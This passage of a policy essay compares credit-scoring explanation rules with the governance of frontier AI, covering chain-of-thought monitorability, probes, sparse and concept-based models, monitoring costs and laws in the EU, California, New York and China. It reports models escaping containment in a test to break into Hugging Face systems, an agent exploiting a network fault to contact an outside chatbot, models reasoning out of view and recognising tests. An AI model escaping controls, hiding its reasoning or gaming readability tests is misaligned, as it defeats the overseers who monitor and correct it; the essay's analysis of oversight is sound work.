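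Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki contributed to the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such declines. OpenAI did report this one. It also promised not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. The card does not specify the limit. Meanwhile, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

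Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, since GPT-6.2 followed in November. But AISI's evidence covers several developers' models and supports the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### Why better models write less down

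The decline seems to come largely from progress itself. Developers judge a base model, which is a language model before its later training, by how well it predicts text it has not seen. The usual measure is perplexity. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

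In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity can reason better without writing anything down, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though they called their measures imperfect proxies.

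In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer draganover gathers evidence for the same relationship and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its data through the same layers several times. Such a network can do more computation before each token, which weakens the argument that long calculations have to pass through text.

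Equifax's constraints improved both prediction and explanation, but with language models, the improvement developers want most makes the model's reasoning less informative.

Training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. If a reader would give an answer a probability of 0.2 after seeing only the question, and 0.8 after seeing the reasoning too, the reasoning has made the answer four times as probable, which counts as two bits of information. The method needs no monitor during training, so it gives the model no direct incentive to write reasoning that would satisfy a monitor.

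Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this approach on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it. All three became easier to monitor. The approach also helped with models whose reasoning was intact, where monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. One worry is that a chain of thought could predict the output perfectly, simply by stating the answer, without explaining what caused it. The reasoning did become more relevant to the final answer, which is somewhat reassuring, but test models with a known fault are an easier case than a frontier model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

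### Language models built to be inspectable

Some researchers change the model itself, as Equifax and FICO did. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an OpenAI team trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For a given task, they then removed every part the model could do without, leaving what is called a circuit.

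One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit detects the opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, looks back to it when the text ends, and copies its type. A person can follow each step. When the researchers switched off only the parts in a circuit and left the rest running, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the network relied on the circuit. This is stronger evidence than a lender has that reasons computed after a decision are the ones that produced it.

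The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team had difficulty keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. At those rates, the sparse equivalent of a hypothetical $1 billion training run would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Part of the difference may be due to hardware, because today's chips are designed for networks in which nearly every weight is in use.

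The OpenAI team also tried to avoid the penalty by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with mathematical "bridges" that translate between the two. A researcher could then study the readable sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. This resembles BBVA's proposal to train an interpretable copy of a credit model, and in both cases the copy may not match the original. The bridges connect the models layer by layer, but someone would still have to measure any mismatch.

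Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model with 8 billion parameters that can trace any token it produces to parts of the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to its training data. An operator can also strengthen or weaken a concept's influence on the output without retraining the model. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

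If that holds up, designing a model around readable concepts sacrifices little performance at this size. But Steerling is small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which comes to 6.5 × 10^22 for Steerling. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, about 150 times as many. Steerling performs in the range of other small models, but that doesn't show how the design would compare at the frontier, where nobody has tried it.

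A forum commenter raises a more basic objection to *Steerling-8B*. As the commenter understands the design, a layer breaks the network's final internal state into concepts, and training pushes those concepts to match human labels. The model could then look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs can partly answer this by turning a concept down and checking whether the output changes, which tests causation. A full answer would require the model to pass that test for a large share of its concepts, and the network would have to use a concept labelled "medical advice" in the way a reader would expect from the label.

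Even if every concept passed, only the last step of such a model would be readable. That step works rather like a scorecard, in which active concepts add to or subtract from the score of each possible next word. The earlier layers, which determine which concepts are active, would remain a black box. The Idaho claimants were in a similar position when they had the budget formula but not the assessment that supplied its inputs.

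### Reading a finished model from its internal activity

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and study the numbers inside it. This doesn't make the model less capable, and it is the closest equivalent to computing Shapley values for a lender's boosted trees.

The cheapest tool is a probe. A researcher collects the model's internal activity on examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fits a logistic regression to tell them apart:

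probability of deception = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of numbers in one layer, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The model has to compute h anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation. The probe has the same form as the lender's regression, but nobody knows what the individual numbers in h mean. A probe also detects only what someone thought to look for, and only as well as the examples represent it. OpenAI lists this kind of monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating for Astra, so it does not yet replace reading the chain of thought.

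More ambitious methods try to explain how a model arrives at an answer. The main obstacle is that an ordinary network reuses its parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In sparse models, the researchers found individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, and a weight of zero needs no explanation. They could not do the same for ordinary models, even one with only 70 million parameters.

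That result concerns single weights, and researchers may do better with larger units. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced the internal steps of one of the company's smaller models and found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, all of them short. Even those explanations captured only part of the calculation. The methods have improved since, but no one can yet explain most of what a frontier model does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

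Post hoc reasons in credit are more complete than an account of a language model's internal activity. Shapley shares cover the whole gap between two scores, while the account leaves out an unknown amount, which might include whatever worries a regulator. Its one advantage over the written chain of thought is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes, though it is unclear whether that will remain true as models change. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in 2026 to assess how methods of auditing, monitoring and investigating AI may all erode.

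### Which costs are known

Lenders can measure what they lose by using a readable model, in AUC points or bad debts. Frontier developers can do this only for small parts of the problem. The extra computing that sparse models need was measured on tiny models, so any figure for a frontier model is a guess. Better hardware might reduce the extra computing, or the readable circuits might disappear as the models grow. For concept-based models, the evidence is one company's comparison at 8 billion parameters.

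The cost of longer written reasoning is easier to measure, because a developer can run two models on the same tasks and compare the bills. OpenAI must also know what it spends on monitoring Astra, but it has described the cost only as "significant". No developer has publicly measured how much capability it would lose by refusing every change to training or design that makes reasoning less readable.

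Keeping a frontier model's reasoning readable has almost certainly become harder. When Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025, models had to reason in text to do hard tasks, so readability took little extra work and developers mainly had to avoid spoiling it. By late 2026, a developer that wanted the same readability had to accept longer reasoning, add a training stage whose effect on frontier models is unproven, or hold back a better base model. It is less clear whether inspecting a model's internals has become harder, because both the methods and the models they need to explain have become more capable.

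A developer could refuse to release any model that scored lower on readability than its predecessor. It would then give up whatever the new model could do that the old one couldn't. With Astra, OpenAI would have given up better behaviour as well as greater ability, which is why it could defend the release on safety grounds while reporting that it could see less of how the model reasoned.

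## What governments now require of frontier developers, and how far the earlier record applies

OpenAI could decide for itself whether Astra's reasoning was readable enough to release. The main laws on frontier models in the European Union, California and China require developers to document, test and report. As enacted, none prescribes a model's form or sets a minimum readability for its reasoning.

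### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating design. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that records the architecture, the number of parameters, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. A developer can meet this requirement with a completely opaque network, as long as it records the design and the reasons for it. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

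The duty to reduce risks could force a developer to change a model. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to act, but it could choose to filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or restrict who may use it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, gives examples of such measures and mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the emerging ones. This is the nearest European rules come to requiring readable reasoning, and a company that has signed the code can still choose other measures.

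California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law requires developers to report such deception but not to build models whose deception would be easier to detect.

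New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version they later agreed on with the governor dropped that ban.

A developer can meet much of what these laws require with one policy document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models under the Californian law and systemic-risk models under the EU Act. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. A lender cannot satisfy the credit-notice rule with a single document, because it must give the reasons for each refusal.

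In China, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The 2023 rules on generative AI also govern the sources of training data and the content of answers. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms encourage but do not require companies to make their ranking and display of content explainable, and explaining those is different from explaining a language model's internal workings.

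US federal policy relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise signed on September 29, 2026, by President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It calls for internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The arrangement resembles model risk management at a bank, but without the government examiner.

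Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

| Rule | Document or publish | Test | Report incidents | Build differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Architecture and design choices, for regulators | Yes | Yes | Reduce risks, by methods the developer chooses |
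| California SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | Describe risk assessments | Within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | Describe risk assessments | Within 72 hours | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Register algorithms | Security assessment | Illegal content | Control training data and answers |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Internal and outside checks | To the board | Add internal controls |

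### What OpenAI gave up without a mandate

OpenAI made its largest concessions after an accident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each type of work before resuming it. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost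 and delays to frontier research".

It also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every run that used tools. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

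OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. If both share a fixed supply of computing, about 83 per cent goes to the models and 17 per cent to monitoring. Few public figures show how much computing frontier developers use for oversight, and this one is rough because the amount varies a lot between types of work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out how the company now controls a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the paper in detail. OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Its own strongest models keep trying to break the containment. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if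 the researcher's program has no stop function.

Before staff can use a model outside containment, it must be tested for alignment and for how easily people can monitor it. The tests make readability part of a release decision, and none of the laws above goes that far. But OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it.

An incident on September 20 tested these controls. An agent working on a training task that involved searching found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

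OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, is a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

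These measures mainly slowed OpenAI down and used computing power. The pauses also delayed whatever abilities the halted runs would have produced. None of the measures made the model itself easier to inspect or stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. The company wrote that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see much of this material and publish their conclusions.

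Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive findings but can't veto publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that some is missing. A borrower who gets a letter listing four reasons for a refusal usually doesn't know whether anything was left out.

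Secrecy caused less trouble in an earlier assessment on a different subject. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, so that METR could assess whether agents inside the companies might misbehave. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. Developers seem willing to let outsiders read a model's reasoning when doing so reveals little about how they built the model.

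Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR has close social ties to people at AI companies and too few staff. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, so it doesn't account for the limits on redaction. Its point about authority still holds, since a bank can't revoke its examiners' access.

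### Proposals to require readable models

Governments could turn some of these voluntary measures into law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to require developers to secure their systems. A rule meant to keep models readable would have to go further and stop developers from training or releasing a model that people could no longer monitor well enough.

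OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, is the nearest published proposal and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, which are "evolving limits" on AI's intelligence and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before AI passes each capability threshold. According to Downes, OpenAI points to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress.

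A limit on perplexity would also affect readability, since models with lower perplexity can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. But the limit would control readability only loosely, because a developer could comply and still make the reasoning harder to follow by changing the network's design.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers, because each may split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a document into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. Another gives the whole document exactly the same probability but divides it into 800 longer tokens. Its perplexity is

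4^(1000/800) ≈ 5.7

so it would look much weaker although it predicts the document equally well. A regulator would need to measure prediction per character, on text that no developer had used in training.

Downes dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the first principle, because an evolving limit can rise whenever a developer reaches it. The second principle has more substance, since it would put the burden of proof on the developer. The CFPB put a similar burden on lenders in a 2022 circular, which it withdrew after about three years.

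A more direct rule would set a minimum score on tests of readability. For instance, a regulator could run hint tests like OpenAI's, using hints the developer had not seen. The regulator could keep the reasoning confidential, as METR did, which would answer the objection that publishing raw chains of thought helps rivals copy a model.

A harder objection is that nobody knows where to set the minimum. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, Amodei wrote that the methods were too immature for a mandate and that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they used interpretability in testing. The methods have since improved, but OpenAI still hasn't disclosed the limit it set on how much readability its models may lose.

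A developer might also train its model to pass the test. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues saw this danger in rewarding reasoning that looks good. A lender's choice of a convenient reference group is milder because it leaves the lender's factors and scores unchanged, whereas training can change both the model's reasoning and what it writes.

Requiring readability could also keep a safer model off the market. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour less than half as often as it flagged Astra's predecessor, yet a strict readability minimum might have blocked Astra's release. In credit, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess found that a regulator often does better by checking for the behaviour it fears than by requiring a simple model. Such checks work less well for frontier models, because a regulator can check only for dangers that someone has thought of, and a capable model may recognise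 that it is being tested.

### The five conditions

Explanation mandates seem most likely to change a model when its builders would lose little by using an inspectable substitute, somebody can check the explanations, a regulator can block the system, rivals face the same rule, and the people affected can complain about individual decisions.

| Condition | Credit | Public services | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
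| Cheap inspectable substitute | Usually | Often | No |
| Explanation that someone can check | Easily for scorecards | Yes, after disclosure | In part |
| Power to block deployment | Limited in the US | Courts | EU and China |
| Same rule for rivals | Notices yes, supervision no | Few rivals | Only within a jurisdiction |
| Individual complaints | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

#### A substitute at small loss

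Lenders usually lost little by keeping a scorecard, and several contested public systems were already formulas or short rules that agencies could have disclosed without losing any accuracy.

Frontier developers have no inspectable model that can do the same work as their opaque ones. They can monitor an opaque model at a cost of about 20 per cent, which may be reasonable, but monitoring doesn't make the model inspectable. It would also become less useful if the model's reasoning grew harder to read, though it might cost just as much.

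#### An explanation that can be checked

An outsider with a scorecard and an applicant's file can recalculate every reason. The Idaho claimants could examine the state's formula once the state disclosed it. Reasons computed for a black-box credit model are harder to verify, because several different lists of reasons may be defensible.

A frontier developer can plant influences and check whether a model's chain of thought reveals them, but this does not test whether it would reveal a motive that nobody planted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a LessWrong summary of one of his essays, reports that he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is steadily becoming less effective.

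Outsiders also find it difficult to repeat a check. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A second evaluator could not repeat METR's October assessment from what METR was allowed to publish.

#### A regulator able to block deployment

American lenders kept using scorecards for decades although no regulator had ordered them to. Courts halted public scoring systems, but the agencies rarely replaced them with more inspectable ones. In that record, the power to block a system was neither necessary nor sufficient to get an inspectable one built, and whether a cheap substitute was available seems to have mattered more.

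Enforcement could matter more for frontier models, because a developer with no easy substitute for its model has little reason to comply voluntarily. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that breaks EU rules. Chinese authorities can refuse to register a service. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the state's law doesn't require approval before release.

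Even strong government control over releases would not have covered the July break-in, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. A frontier model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, unlike a bank's credit model, which can't reject anyone until the bank uses it. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before training can continue fits this danger better than a rule that applies at release.

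#### Rivals under the same rule

All US lenders must give reasons when they deny credit, so a lender that invests in accurate letters doesn't lose customers to a competitor that can legally skip them. Bank supervision applied less evenly because it never covered independent online lenders. Public agencies seldom have to worry about losing people to competitors. A person in Idaho who needs Medicaid can't apply to a competing Medicaid office, and the agency doesn't lose revenue if its model is less accurate than another state's.

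Frontier developers compete with companies that may not have accepted the same limits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that would call for such a pause. The Next Web adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that pauses alone still loses time to its competitors.

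The White House accord has the same terms for all six signatories, but no Chinese developer signed it and nobody can enforce it. The EU rules bind every company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. A developer could keep its best model out of Europe and use it elsewhere, but a bank that wants to lend to Americans has no similar way to avoid the notice rule.

#### People who can complain

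Much of the evidence about public systems came from complaints. In Idaho, staff raised most of the budgets they reconsidered, a sign of error that the formula alone didn't reveal. Refused borrowers can also complain, but they know less, because the letter they receive lists the factors in the decision without the points for each.

People harmed by a frontier model often have no decision to appeal. A user who gets bad advice can report it, but can rarely show that the model treated them differently from other users. Hugging Face could identify a specific injury, but future victims might not know that an AI model was involved. For the largest risks, complaints would come too late to prevent the harm. Incident reports under the EU and California laws partly make up for these limits, but the developer writes them and has to notice the incident first.

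The older duties can still affect frontier models through the companies that use them. If a US lender used a language model to refuse applicants, the lender would have to give each applicant accurate reasons. It could ask the developer for a model that gives faithful reasons. More likely, it would use the language model to read payslips and bank statements, and put the resulting figures into a scorecard that makes the decision. The applicant's reasons would then come from the scorecard, which is a readable model, and the developer would not need to change anything.

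### Mandates as a source of better technology

One reading of the credit record is that mandates create demand for inspectable technology and so make it cheaper. Equifax constrained its neural networks so that they could produce reasons for refusals, and found that the constrained networks also predicted better. A builder that assumed explanation must reduce accuracy would have had no reason to try this. Today anyone can impose similar constraints with free software.

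On this reading, inspectable language models are expensive because little money has gone into developing them. Developers earn money from capable models and little from inspectable ones. A law with a fixed date would give chip makers, software vendors and researchers a reason to work on inspectable models. OpenAI's conduct lends this some support. Once it required monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluation of its most capable models, it built in weeks a system that it had not built during years of optional monitoring.

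The main weakness in the comparison with credit is that Equifax had a much easier problem. Its networks had a few dozen inputs, and an expert could state in advance which way each should move the score. Nobody can do that for the text a language model reads. Demand for explanations in credit also led to the software that let lenders keep black-box models. A badly designed mandate for frontier models could similarly produce models that write reassuring reasoning but remain just as opaque.

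### Mandates as a price regulators stopped asking

On the opposing reading, regulators obtained inspectable models only where using them required little sacrifice, and relaxed their demands once complex models became profitable. Lenders already used scorecards when Congress and the Federal Reserve Board wrote the notice rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled for an explanation that any credit model can provide, and SCHUFA adopted a readable score when better data made up for the lost accuracy.

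American bank supervisors loosened their test of a model's soundness in 2026, after large banks had already adopted machine learning. The revised test excludes generative AI. If regulators relented over a few points of AUC, they are unlikely to insist on a rule that would deprive a developer of its best product. New York's legislators dropped their ban on releasing dangerous models before the law took effect.

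The timing of the American changes doesn't prove that profitable models caused them. The CFPB withdrew its circulars along with many other guidance documents, so a general wish to deregulate better explains that decision. The duty to give accurate reasons also remained in force after every change.

The two readings predict different outcomes for a future mandate. If demand for explanation leads to more efficient methods, the computing that OpenAI needs for monitoring should fall below 20 per cent while its monitors catch at least as much, and the penalty for sparse models should shrink as researchers build larger ones. If regulators require only what is easy to provide, the first developer to show that a rule would delay an important model should get an exemption.
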